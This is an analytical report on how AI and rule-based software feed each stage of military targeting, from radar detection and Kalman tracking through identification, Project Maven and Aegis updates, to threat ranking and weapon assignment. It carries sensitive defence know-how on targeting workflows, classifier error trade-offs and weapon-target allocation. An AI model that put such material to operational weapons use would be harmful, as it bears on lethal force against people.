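# Where AI enters the targeting chain, from sensing to weapons release

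## The stages of an engagement and the words used for them

The engagement chain, which military writers call the kill chain, is the sequence of steps from first detecting an object to checking what a weapon did to it. Each step needs the one before it, so a break anywhere stops the attack. The same sequence applies to an aircrew hunting for a missile launcher and to a warship shooting down a missile aimed at it.

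Computers have done parts of this work for decades. More recently, armed forces and manufacturers have added software that learns from data, and they now describe a wide range of products as using artificial intelligence (AI). The label is too broad to be useful, because it covers both software that cleans up a radar picture and software that picks the object a missile will hit. Anyone judging a particular interceptor, anti-ship missile or naval combat system needs to know where in the chain it uses AI and where a person still decides.

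### Six steps, followed on one ship

American doctrine divides the chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' common doctrine on targeting, gives a detailed public account. The services also share a working manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), but its distribution is restricted, so outsiders know the steps in outline and have to guess how a given crew carries them out.

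Suppose a frigate is escorting merchant ships when its radar detects an anti-ship missile coming over the horizon, 27 kilometres away. The missile is flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. The crew has ninety seconds before impact and rather less time to decide, because an interceptor needs time to reach the missile.

In the find step, the radar picks up an echo low over the water. Many such echoes come from waves, birds or fishing boats, so at this point the crew has only something worth a closer look, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call an emerging target. The crew may take it up as a potential target, keep watching if they are still unsure, or discard it. Doctrine also provides for giving the planners any target that can wait, but the frigate will not use this option.

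To fix the object is to establish exactly where and what it is. The crew turns more sensors on it, and identification, the judgement of what an object is and whose it is, happens at this stage. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) divides identification into three levels: first whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, where possible, its intent, which its course relative to friendly forces may reveal. The object the frigate is tracking is fast and low, heads straight for the ship, and does not answer the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

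The crew needs positive identification, which is reasonable certainty that this particular object is a valid military target. That certainty must still hold just before firing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place positive identification in the fix step. Italy does the same for fast-moving cases in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016). The version of the sequence it cites there has a seventh step, "exploit", between engaging and assessing. Because the fix step can come well before the shot, and the situation can change in between, the American doctrine adds a wider check called combat identification, which a crew must complete before the engagement and keep up throughout it.

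A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position and motion, which it builds from repeated detections. If the radar loses the missile, the crew has to fix it again and perhaps find it again. On a ship, tracking usually starts before the crew has fixed the object, contrary to the textbook order, because the combat system opens a track after the first few detections and then uses the object's speed and height to identify it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for this, noting that some targets need continuous tracking from the moment of detection.

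The fourth step, confusingly called "target", is deciding whether to attack and choosing the means. Staff check that the object meets the commander's criteria and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a unit may use force) allow an attack. They estimate the harm to bystanders, match a weapon to the object and get the engagement approved. On the frigate, the crew only have to choose between an interceptor and a gun, quickly check whether a friendly helicopter is in the way, and get approval from whoever holds the authority.

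Then the ship engages. The people who will carry out the order must receive and understand it. The interceptor launches while the crew keeps watching for anything that would change the decision.

Assessment is the stage of checking whether the shot worked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider the first look generally insufficient for recommending another attack, but they allow a second shot after a confirmed miss. A frigate with twenty seconds left to respond will rely on that exception.

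The steps may run in parallel. When one platform carries both the sensors and the weapon, finding and fixing a target can be nearly simultaneous, and approval can take much less time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give aircraft as their example, but a frigate with its own radar and missiles fits equally well.

### From months to seconds

The six steps are part of a much slower process, NATO's targeting cycle. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, describes the cycle's six phases in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018). The commander sets objectives; staff develop a list of targets; staff work out which weapons suit each target; the commander approves and assigns the targets; units plan and carry out the missions; analysts assess the results. Find, fix, track, target, engage and assess all belong to the fifth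 phase. In the second phase, analysts may need many months and outside experts to understand an oil refinery well enough to attack the right part of it.

In planned targeting, which doctrine calls deliberate, the U.S. Air Force works 72 to 96 hours ahead of the day of the attack. Each day's missions go into one order, and about five orders are usually in progress at once, from one in early planning to one whose results analysts are still studying. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the order, and may have to finish in minutes.

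The 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* replaced the terms "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic". The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* says the new terms do not distinguish fixed targets from mobile ones, because planners can schedule an attack on a mobile target if they know about it early enough.

The U.S. Air Force holds that dynamic targeting follows the same steps in substance as deliberate targeting, but with different timing. The same checks can fit into minutes partly because they are run simultaneously, but mostly because commanders settle priorities, rules of engagement and acceptable risk before any target appears, and keep aircraft on call.

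A ship under attack is an extreme case, arguably outside the targeting process. Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her analysis on the ground that nobody runs an elaborate targeting process with a missile inbound. That seems to describe correctly what the crew does in those ninety seconds, but the legal duty to verify a target still applies. People made many of the judgements earlier, when they wrote the rules of engagement and chose the combat system's settings, so an assessor who looks only at the ninety seconds will miss them.

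### Twenty-eight functions, eight methods

Six steps are too coarse for deciding where AI might help. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), by Johnson, Green and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, divides them into 28 functions: three under find, seven under fix, five under track, six under target, five under engage and two under assess. This separates "classify" from "identify", and "issue order" from "attack target". The second distinction matters because a company that advertises AI for engagement could mean either function, and they are very different tasks to give a machine.

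For each function the team scored eight methods of machine learning. Four of these are simple by current standards:

- Clustering sorts data into groups by similarity, with no need for anyone to label the examples first.
- Association searches large datasets for if-then regularities.
- Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as a time, from a straight-line relation.
- Logistic regression predicts a category, often a yes or a no.

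The remaining four were random forests, which combine many decision trees; naive Bayes, which calculates the probability of each category; neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation; and generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fake examples and another is trained to detect them.

A method could score +1, 0 or −1 on each of four criteria: the kind of output the function needs, the kind of learning the available data permit, how well the user must be able to understand the result, and the number of input variables. The published example is "confirm impact", the check that a weapon has struck. Clustering scored the full 4 points, logistic regression and association scored 1 each, and neural networks scored −1, having lost a point for being hard to explain.

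Only clustering, association, logistic regression and linear regression reached the final map. Explainability is part of the reason, though the scorecard for the "confirm impact" function suggests it is not the only one. Without the explainability question, clustering still wins there by 3 points to 0, but neural networks tie with logistic regression and association instead of scoring below them.

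The map is weak evidence. Johnson and colleagues describe the scoring as subjective, and they scored the general character of each method, not its performance on radar data. Some of the results look odd. For example, the map recommends association for verifying the rules of engagement, which would mean mining data for patterns to check rules that people have already written down. Johnson and colleagues also point out that assigning one method to each function presupposes a design that keeps the functions separate. The map does not show what any navy has in service.

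The map is also out of date. Its scores come from *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), a master's project by six students, who state that the views are their own and not the Navy's. The eight methods leave out neural networks, the usual tool for recognising objects in images, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which became widely known a year later. The list of 28 functions is much less dated than the recommendations attached to it.

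### Who wrote the rule, and who pulls the trigger

Writers on military AI often confuse how software came to behave as it does with whether it can use force by itself.

Rule-based automation acts on conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, a rule might mark an object as hostile if it is closing on the ship above a certain speed and does not answer the challenge. Engineers can read and dispute such a rule, whereas in machine learning they fit the software's behaviour to data, and there may be no readable rule to examine. Johnson and colleagues borrow a rough chronology that places rule-based expert systems in the 1970s through the 1990s and statistical learning in the years since 2000. Most automatic firing modes began as rule-based automation.

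A written rule goes wrong in situations its author did not think of, while a learned model goes wrong when the world stops resembling its training data, and the user may have no sign that this has happened. The two can be hard to tell apart, since association produces if-then rules that look just like hand-written ones. Those rules still count as machine learning because they were derived from data rather than chosen by a person.

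*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the clearest comparison of the two systems' roles in the use of force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It uses a target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as signs of a permitted kind of target. A decision-support system provides information or recommendations, and a human makes at least one decision before force is used.

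An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and some writers include landmines in the category. A system that uses machine learning extensively can still be only decision support if a person makes the decision to attack. Autonomous weapons operate only during the execution of a mission, whereas decision-support software can be used at any stage of the larger targeting cycle, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage afterwards.

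Blanchard and Bruun also contrast how mistakes lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a threat, it attacks unless something stops it. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a safeguard, but their effectiveness depends on circumstances. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Even without that bias, an officer who has fifteen seconds and no information except the software's label for a track is a weak safeguard.

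The same hardware can also fall into more than one category. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system falls into. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on its mode of use, so a single answer for the whole product is incomplete. Blanchard and Bruun suggest asking under what conditions the system works in each way, what its hardware and software make possible (a connection to a launcher, for instance), and who has to authorise what.

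### Why "human in the loop" needs a stage

A person can be involved in firing a weapon in three ways. Approval, usually called human in the loop, means a person must consent to each shot. Supervision, or human on the loop, means the system fires unless a person vetoes the shot. Activation, or human out of the loop, means a person switches the system on within set limits and has no further part in individual shots. Only systems that require approval count as decision support. A supervised system is still autonomous by SIPRI's definition because it can work without the human.

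Labels on equipment can be misleading. Ekelhof mentions aircraft whose crews flick a "consent" switch at the start of the mission, after which the aircraft release decoys automatically when their electronics register jamming. Flicking the switch is activation, despite its label.

Even a correct label, such as "human in the loop", leaves out the stage at which the human decides. On one frigate, software might identify an incoming object, rank it as the most urgent threat and propose a weapon, with an officer approving the launch. On another, an officer might examine the sensor data and decide what the object is, after which the system chooses the weapon and when to fire it. Both navies can truthfully say that there is a human in the loop. If the object is an airliner, the second officer is making the decision where the mistake would arise. The first officer sees a hostile symbol and a countdown,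 and would have to doubt the software's identification to catch the mistake.

Ekelhof argues that looking for human control only at the trigger misses most of the work of targeting. People select targets in several phases of the targeting cycle, often long before anyone prepares a weapon, and by one estimate she cites, intelligence staff do some 85 to 90 percent of the work. Her argument is strongest for planned strikes. For a ship defending itself, the equivalent earlier decision is the choice of settings and rules, and an assessor should ask who made it and when.

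### What to ask at each stage

Public evidence that a system uses AI for some function comes in three grades. The function is fielded if an official account says it is in service, trialled if someone has reported a test of it, and claimed if only the maker vouches for it. The chatbot that Blanchard and Bruun describe, which a US company advertised as a help in choosing munitions, is claimed because the only evidence is the advertisement. The Naval Postgraduate School map falls outside these grades because it covers possible uses, not an actual product. Each function of a weapon is graded separately, because a missile may have been in service for twenty years while the only evidence for its new recognition software is a press release. "Fielded" means only that an armed force uses the function, and does not indicate its error rate.

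Once the grade is settled, an assessor can ask the same five questions at every stage: what goes in, what comes out, who can change it, how much time there is, and what an error would look like.

"Who can change it" covers more than the veto at the end. Can an operator relabel a track, or only accept the label? Can the crew alter the target profile at sea, or does that take the manufacturer? The answer on time has to be a figure for a stated situation. Ninety seconds for the whole chain may leave ten for the one decision that a person makes, and two missiles at once may leave five. For the frigate, the other three questions have answers roughly like these:

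| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensor returns; guidance on what to look for | An object worth a closer look | The missile passes for an echo from the waves |
| Fix | The detection; data from further sensors | Identity, position, time left | An airliner gets a hostile label |
| Track | Repeated detections of the object | A running estimate of its position and motion | Two objects cross and their labels swap |
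| Target | The identified object; rules; available weapons | An approved engagement | The only ready interceptor goes to the lesser threat |
| Engage | The approval and the chosen weapon | An order and a shot | The ship fires after the situation has changed |
| Assess | Sensor data from after the shot | A hit, a miss or a second shot | A near miss counts as a kill |

Errors made early in the chain carry through to later steps. If the fix step misidentifies an airliner as a missile, the ship can still shoot down the airliner even if it tracks the target flawlessly, chooses a sensible weapon and accurately reports the hit.

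## Detecting, tracking and identifying an object

Before a frigate's crew can judge whether a radar contact is an airliner or a missile, software has to turn radar returns into detections, detections into a track, and the track into an identity. The first two steps have relied on hand-written mathematics for decades, and much of the third has relied on hand-written rules. A learned classifier, which is a model trained on examples to sort data into categories, can be used at any of these steps.

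### From an echo to a detection

A radar sends out pulses and measures the energy that returns from each small cell of space around the ship. It measures some energy for every cell, because the receiver produces noise and because waves, rain and birds also reflect the pulses. The software reports a detection wherever the energy exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the radar to miss more weak echoes.

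In a textbook model of this trade-off, F is the chance that noise alone crosses the threshold in one cell, and the object's echo fluctuates from look to look but averages S times the strength of the noise. The chance of detecting the object in a single look is then F^(1/(1+S)). With S at 20 and F at one in a million, the radar detects the object 52% of the time. Raising F to one in ten thousand increases that to 64%. If the radar examines a million cells per look, the same change raises the number of false detections from about one to about a hundred per look.

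Radar reflections from the sea are less regular than the noise assumed in the model. Many radars estimate the unwanted reflections, or clutter, around each cell and set the detection threshold relative to that estimate. This keeps the number of false alarms steady, but the radar misses more weak echoes over rough water.

A learned filter could outperform hand-written rules if it picked up patterns in clutter that nobody has managed to write down. Davis (2025), writing for the US Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren, explains in *Breaking through the clutter* that a radar can detect an object but cannot inherently identify it. Mistaking a cloud for a threat may set off needless defensive action, while missing a real threat leaves the ship open to attack. Dahlgren is working with Virginia Tech on deep learning that would draw on months or years of radar data, and the researchers want operators to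 see why the software made its choice. In December 2025 this was still a research project, but the radar maker Terma already promotes a learned classifier for naval radar. In comments to Military Embedded Systems, a company representative claimed that such models can identify targets with more confidence even when the signal barely stands out from the noise.

### From detections to a track

A single detection gives an object's position at one moment. To get its speed and direction, the software links detections into a track. It predicts where the object will be next, compares that prediction with the new detection, and corrects its estimate.

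If the frigate's current estimate puts the missile at 20,000 metres, closing at 300 metres a second, the software predicts a range of 19,400 metres when the radar measures again two seconds later. It searches near that point and finds a detection at 19,340 metres. The prediction assumed a constant speed and the measurement contains noise, so the software moves its estimate only part of the way towards the detection, here half, to 19,370 metres. Because the missile was closer than predicted, the software also raises the estimated speed a little, perhaps to 306 metres a second. The Kalman filter, the standard method since the 1960s, uses the uncertainty of the prediction and of the measurement to calculate how far to move the estimate.

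Tracking also filters out false alarms. Random detections seldom line up along a plausible path, so the software can wait for several that do before it opens a track. Waiting for three more looks takes six of the frigate's ninety seconds.

When objects fly close together, the hard part is deciding which detection belongs to which track. A learned model could help, but there is little public evidence of one in service. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in September 2026 for AI to track space and missile threats. The office said existing tools struggle to separate closely spaced objects and to keep threat models current. The request is decent evidence that the office sees a gap in existing tools, but it doesn't show that anyone has filled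 it.

### From a track to an identity

An object's speed and altitude rule out many possibilities, since no airliner flies at wave height at nearly the speed of sound. Receivers on the ship also pick up the object's radar or radio signals and compare them with a library of known equipment. This doesn't work if the object isn't transmitting, and a match may not show which navy the object belongs to, because two navies may use the same radar.

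A valid reply to the coded friend-or-foe challenge is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because neutral aircraft do not carry the military codes and equipment breaks down.

Machine learning has most clearly replaced hand-written rules in image recognition, because nobody can write down what a destroyer looks like from every angle and in every light. The model trains on pictures that people have labelled, then gives each new picture a category and a score. Some missiles carry their own image recognition for use after launch.

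In a rule-based design, a written rule combines all this evidence into one label. A learned classifier can replace the rule and weigh all the evidence at once. It can also supply one input to the rule, such as a score for the image, while the rule still determines the label. An assessor should find out which arrangement a product uses, because the crew can read the condition that produced the label only if a written rule determines it.

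A product's advertising may not show which of its functions use machine learning. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) describes Iris, software from the company Rebellion Defense that sits on top of a ship's existing combat system. The company's chief executive said Iris would draw attention to an object that identifies itself as an airliner but is too small and slow to be one, to any ship at 95% or more of its top speed, and to an oil tanker going faster than any tanker ever has. These checks are useful, but a programmer could write each of them as a rule in an afternoon. If Iris uses machine learning, it presumably does so for other tasks, perhaps predicting where a track will go next. The company expected tests on two ships in 2026, while a Navy official would say only that the service was pursuing testing plans.

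Camera-based recognition is further along. In October 2026 the US Navy gave Applied Intuition a production contract to put a vessel-recognition system on five destroyers, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels, and warns the bridge of any on a dangerous course. The contract is firmer evidence than a claim, but the system will not be fielded until the ships have it. Its labels will also appear in the combat information centre, where the crew directs combat. There, a wrong label may contribute to a decision to fire, whereas on the bridge it would only make someone check with binoculars. Testing the system as a navigation aid would therefore not cover its use in combat.

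Peck (2026) reported in August, in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, that the US Navy had trialled AI-assisted sonar for finding submarines at a multinational exercise in the Pacific.

### The weights files on Aegis ships

The most detailed public claim about learned identification at sea concerns Aegis, the combat system that links sensors and weapons on American cruisers and destroyers. *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (April 2026), published by Aegis's maker, Lockheed Martin, describes a loop between ship and shore. Mission data from the ships goes to the company's AI centre, where specialists analyse it with the help of algorithms and use the results to update what the company calls "weights" files. In machine learning, weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's behaviour depends on them. The company says the new file helps the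 radar better separate true threats from other tracks.

Lockheed Martin says the analysis takes hours instead of the weeks it took manually, and that improvements now reach the ship in days or even hours instead of months. The underlying certified software does not change. The Navy and the company also want to move the processing on board, using a kit of processors and software, which could make updates almost immediate.

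Lockheed Martin writes that Aegis "learns from every mission", but in the process it describes, people ashore prepare each update. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes offline learning, in which training stops before use, from online learning, in which the model keeps changing while it works. Aegis as described learns offline. Processing on board would bring it closer to online learning, which in the ICRC's view adds a further layer of unpredictability. How close depends on whether a person still tests each new file before the radar uses it, and Lockheed Martin does not say.

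It is also unclear how much of the file is learned. If staff used to do the same work by hand, some of the "weights" may be ordinary settings that software now helps choose.

US officials have confirmed in general terms that Aegis software was updated quickly, but have not confirmed that machine learning accounts for the speed. In Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024), Rear Admiral Wilson Marks said that ships in the Red Sea had received quick software updates, some of which helped against drones, but he would not discuss what had changed. An Aegis programme officer said in Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks* (2024) that fixes had taken between two weeks and three months. In the same month as Lockheed Martin's account, Taylor's *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system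 performance* (2026) reported that the admiral in charge of the Navy's combat systems credited automated testing and virtualised systems for the speed.

*Aegis Modernization Program*, the public assessment for fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), does not mention machine learning either. It notes continuing concerns about the stability of the software in the older Aegis radar. The office had too little data to judge the effectiveness of the current family of Aegis versions or of the newest version. In December 2024 or later, the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance still treated machine learning in Aegis as something that a redesign would eventually allow.

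Rapid software updates for Aegis are therefore in operational use, but it has only been claimed that learned weights improve its radar. The figures of two weeks and a few hours do not necessarily conflict, since the official figures date from 2024 and cover whole fixes, while the shortest of Lockheed Martin's figures covers only the analysis.

### Project Maven

Learned recognition of objects in imagery is much better documented, largely because one American programme has been so heavily reported. Project Maven began in 2017 to run computer vision over drone video that analysts had no time to watch. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that puts the algorithms' detections alongside many other sources of intelligence. Maven is clearly fielded. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six,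 eight, ten" older data systems.

Maven works mainly in the find and fix steps. Its algorithms search more ground and water than people could and mark objects for someone to check. Early in 2024 they located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, according to a Bloomberg report cited in OODA Loop's *AI warfare becomes real for US military with Project Maven* (2024). Commercial firms offer similar searches. The US agency that handles satellite imagery hired Maxar in 2025 to detect and classify ships, aircraft and vehicles automatically, according to Taylor's *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (2025).

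How well the algorithms work is harder to establish. The best source is Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project and discussed it with The Wire China. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the book and adds details from it. Further figures from Bloomberg come second-hand through Nordot, a news distributor.

| Setting | Reported performance | Source |
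|---|---|---|
| Drone video, Somalia, early years | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Philippines, after training in deserts | Accuracy of 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| Recognising a tank | About 60%, or 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | Nordot |

The Somalia figure measures false alarms, the share of marked objects that were something else, while the tank figure reflects misses, because it is the share of tanks that the software recognised. A programme can improve either number by making the other worse, just as a radar engineer can by moving the threshold, so neither means much alone. Manson also says the team struggled to measure accuracy because it had no baseline for human performance, which is a reason to treat the 84% with some caution.

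It is still fairly clear from the table that performance collapsed whenever the background or the objects changed. In Ukraine, it started to recover once the team had gathered new images and had the models retrained. In 2023 the team began a separate, large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson nevertheless reports that accuracy is lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera.

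### What a flag is worth

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one track in 1,000 is a missile, and a classifier catches 99% of missiles but wrongly flags 1% of all other tracks. Among 100,000 tracks, 100 are missiles and 99,900 are other objects. The classifier flags 99 of the missiles and 999 of the other objects, so only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tracks, or about 9%, are missiles.

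Most of the classifier's flags are false because missiles are so rare in ordinary traffic that even a small error rate on everything else produces more flags than the missiles do. If the ship sails into a raid in which one track in ten is a missile, the same classifier, with the same error rates, is right about 92% of the time when it flags something. An assessor can therefore learn very little from a maker's claim of "99% accuracy" about how likely a track marked hostile is to be a missile. The assessor also needs the rate of false flags and a realistic estimate of the traffic.

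A second sensor can help a great deal. Suppose an infrared camera with its own classifier has the same error rates as the radar, and its errors are independent of the radar's. The table shows the results for the 100,000 tracks.

| Condition for a hostile label | Missiles labelled | Other objects labelled | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar flags the track | 99 | 999 | 9% |
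| Both sensors flag it, with independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Both flag it, but half of the radar's false flags have a cause that also misleads the camera | 98 | 505 | 16% |
| Either sensor flags it | 100 | 1,988 | 5% |

The increase from 9% to 91% depends entirely on the two sensors making errors independently. If both perform poorly in heavy rain, they are likely to make errors at the same time. Two classifiers trained on the same badly labelled examples may share mistakes even on a clear day. Requiring both sensors to agree also doubles the number of missiles missed, from one to two in a hundred. A navy that cannot accept the additional misses may let either sensor raise the alarm, but it will then get more false alarms than with the radar alone.

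An assessor can check a claim that the two sensors' errors are independent by asking for the cases in which the first sensor was wrong and counting how often the second was wrong too. If the errors are independent, the second sensor's error rate on those cases is no higher than its usual 1%.

### Objects and seas missing from the training data

Those error rates hold only when conditions resemble the data they came from. A simple classifier must place every object in one of the categories it was trained on, so it labels a new type of drone as whichever category it most resembles, sometimes with a high score. The ICRC attributes such mistakes to software having no concept of the object, and gives the example of software that labels a cat as a football. Manson says Maven's algorithms in Ukraine could not tell an intact tank from one missing its turret. An assessor can test how a system handles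 unfamiliar objects by including some that the maker left out of the training data and checking whether it returns "unknown", and has reason to doubt a system that never does so at sea.

Clutter varies from place to place. Marks calls the Red Sea one of the most difficult areas in the world for radar because of its atmosphere. A classifier that did well in trials off California may do much worse there, so results should be reported by location, weather and sea state rather than as a single average. On board, the early signs of poor performance would be more tracks that vanish after a few looks and more labels that flip between categories.

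Scarce wartime data is probably the hardest of these problems to fix, because very few people have recordings of real anti-ship missiles attacking ships. If a classifier catches all 30 missiles in its test set, that supports a catch rate of about 90% with the usual 95% confidence. To support a rate of 99%, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. Makers can add simulated missiles, but if the same simulator supplied the training data, the test mostly shows that the model has learned how that simulator represents missiles. An assessor should ask how many test cases were real and how many separate attacks they came from, since a hundred recordings of one missile provide far less evidence than recordings of a hundred different missiles.

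Someone also has to label each recorded object. Maven's team first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the images. Labels are harder to check at sea because the wreckage sinks. If engineers then treat the combat system's own label as the truth and it is wrong, retraining will teach the next version to repeat the mistake with more confidence. The maker should be able to say who labelled the data and what evidence they used apart from the system's output.

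### Retraining and certification

Recognition models become less accurate as their training data stops matching current conditions, as companies that sell retraining correctly point out, and retraining is the obvious remedy. Striveworks (2026), a vendor, says it showed the US Navy that it could retrain recognition models within hours and move them between vessels. But each retraining produces a new version of the model that nobody has tested yet.

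Certification normally covers a fixed version of the software. Lockheed Martin says its updates leave the certified baseline unchanged and alter only the weights, with automated testing of the result. This is reassuring about crashes and security holes, which mostly come from code, but less so about identification, because the weights in a learned component determine which objects it labels hostile. Two ships running the same certified code with different weights could label the same aircraft differently.

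An update can also make the radar better against some weapons and worse against others. Marks described tailoring ships' systems to the current adversary, for instance by focusing on the speeds of the missiles and drones that crews were meeting in the Red Sea rather than on Chinese or Russian weapons. Those settings suit the Red Sea, but keeping them when a ship sails for the Pacific would introduce what the ICRC calls transfer context bias, the use of an algorithm outside the context it was designed for.

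The public test schedule is much slower than the updates. DOT&E expects the Navy to finish testing the current family of Aegis versions in fiscal year 2027 and the newest version in 2028. A new weights file every week would produce about a hundred versions in two years. Lockheed Martin plans to update and certify the combat system as a whole every six months, according to Taylor's *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin* (2026). The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

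The US Navy's 2026 AI strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment" and tracks the time from capturing new data to producing a military effect, The Decoder reports in *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. A week spent retesting a weights file counts as delay by that measure.

A ship can run new software on a duplicate of its combat system, fed with live data but disconnected from the weapons, and switch over once the results look stable. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes US Navy plans for such duplicates. The software's maker can also keep a fixed library of old threats and civilian traffic, test every new version against it, and tell the customer where the new version performs worse as well as where it performs better. An assessor should ask for the last few comparisons. If they all show only improvement,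 the library is probably too easy or too close to the training data. The crew should also be able to tell which version they are running and go back to the previous one.

### How the first label shapes the rest

A label changes what happens to a track long before anyone decides to fire. A track marked hostile gets more sensor time and higher priority, and the crew interprets its movements differently. They may see a turn towards the ship as an attack when the symbol is red, even though they might have thought the aircraft was following a bend in its airway if the symbol were white. Maven's display similarly uses yellow boxes for potential targets and blue boxes for friendly forces and protected sites, according to the Wikipedia entry *Project Maven*.

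The officer who approves the shot is meant to be a check, in effect one more sensor, so the officer's judgment also adds more when it is independent of the other sensors. Suppose an officer reviews the 1,098 tracks flagged by the radar alone, examines the underlying data without knowing the label, rejects nine in ten of the false flags and never rejects a real missile. About 100 false flags remain alongside 99 missiles, so about half of the approved targets are missiles. If the officer sees the hostile symbol first and as a result rejects only two in ten of the false flags, about 800 remain and only 11% of the approved targets are missiles, compared with 9% without an officer. The rejection rates are invented, but they show how much the value of approval depends on what the officer sees first. The ICRC likewise warns that an algorithm's bias remains a problem even when a human approves its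 output. Investigators have traced some shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft to misidentification.

A higher volume of targets makes independent checking harder. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding. At 5,000 a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about 17 seconds per target. Kraus relates that one officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

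A high acceptance rate could mean that the officer has stopped checking, or just that the software is good. To tell the difference, a navy can insert deliberately mislabelled tracks into exercises and count how many the crew catch. It can also check what the screen shows. An officer with a few seconds to spare has some means of disagreeing if the screen shows the raw image, the friend-or-foe result and the runner-up category, but none if it shows only a symbol.

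## Ranking threats and choosing the weapon

When several tracks are labelled hostile at once, a frigate's crew has to decide which to deal with first and what to fire at each. Navies call these two jobs threat evaluation and weapon assignment. Warships have had software for both since at least the turn of the century. As far as outsiders can tell, most of it relies on written rules and ordinary optimisation, though makers usually keep the details secret. Both jobs also need a number for how much it would matter if a given missile got through, which no sensor can measure.

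### Which threat comes first

Time to impact is the easy part to calculate, because it is distance divided by closing speed. The missile heading for the frigate is 90 seconds from impact. Suppose a second missile is further from the frigate but only 24 kilometres from one of the merchant ships, and is closing on that ship at 400 metres a second. It will arrive in 60 seconds, so it is more urgent. A system that ranks threats by distance from the frigate would put the two missiles in the wrong order.

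The software therefore also has to work out what each missile threatens. When ships sail close together, a missile may appear to be heading for any of two or three of them until late in its flight.

Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in their review *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, divide threat assessment into capability and intent. Capability is fairly straightforward to judge from how close an object is, what weapons its type carries and how many others accompany it. Intent has to be inferred from indirect signs such as speed, heading, height, pattern of movement and whether the object has switched on a fire-control radar, and Roux and van Vuuren consider this judgement often very subjective. Intent barely matters for an incoming missile, but it is most of the problem in assessing an aircraft, which may be descending towards a ship to attack it or to land at an airport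 on the coast behind it.

Nobody can write down a reliable rule for judging intent, which makes a learned model attractive. But there is little data to train one on, because recordings of old tracks contain positions and speeds but hardly ever what the pilot meant to do. Johnson and colleagues recommended linear regression for judging a threat's urgency, a method that suits time to impact much better than intent.

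### The sum behind an assignment

The textbook method gives each threat a value V, for whatever it endangers, and each interceptor a chance p of stopping it. The chance that a threat survives one interceptor is 1 − p. The chance that it survives several is the product of those figures, provided the interceptors succeed or fail independently. Multiplying by V gives the expected loss from that threat, and the software looks for the assignment with the smallest total:

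expected loss = Σ V × Π (1 − p)

The sum is over the threats, and the product is over the interceptors assigned to each one. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) uses this objective for defence against air attack.

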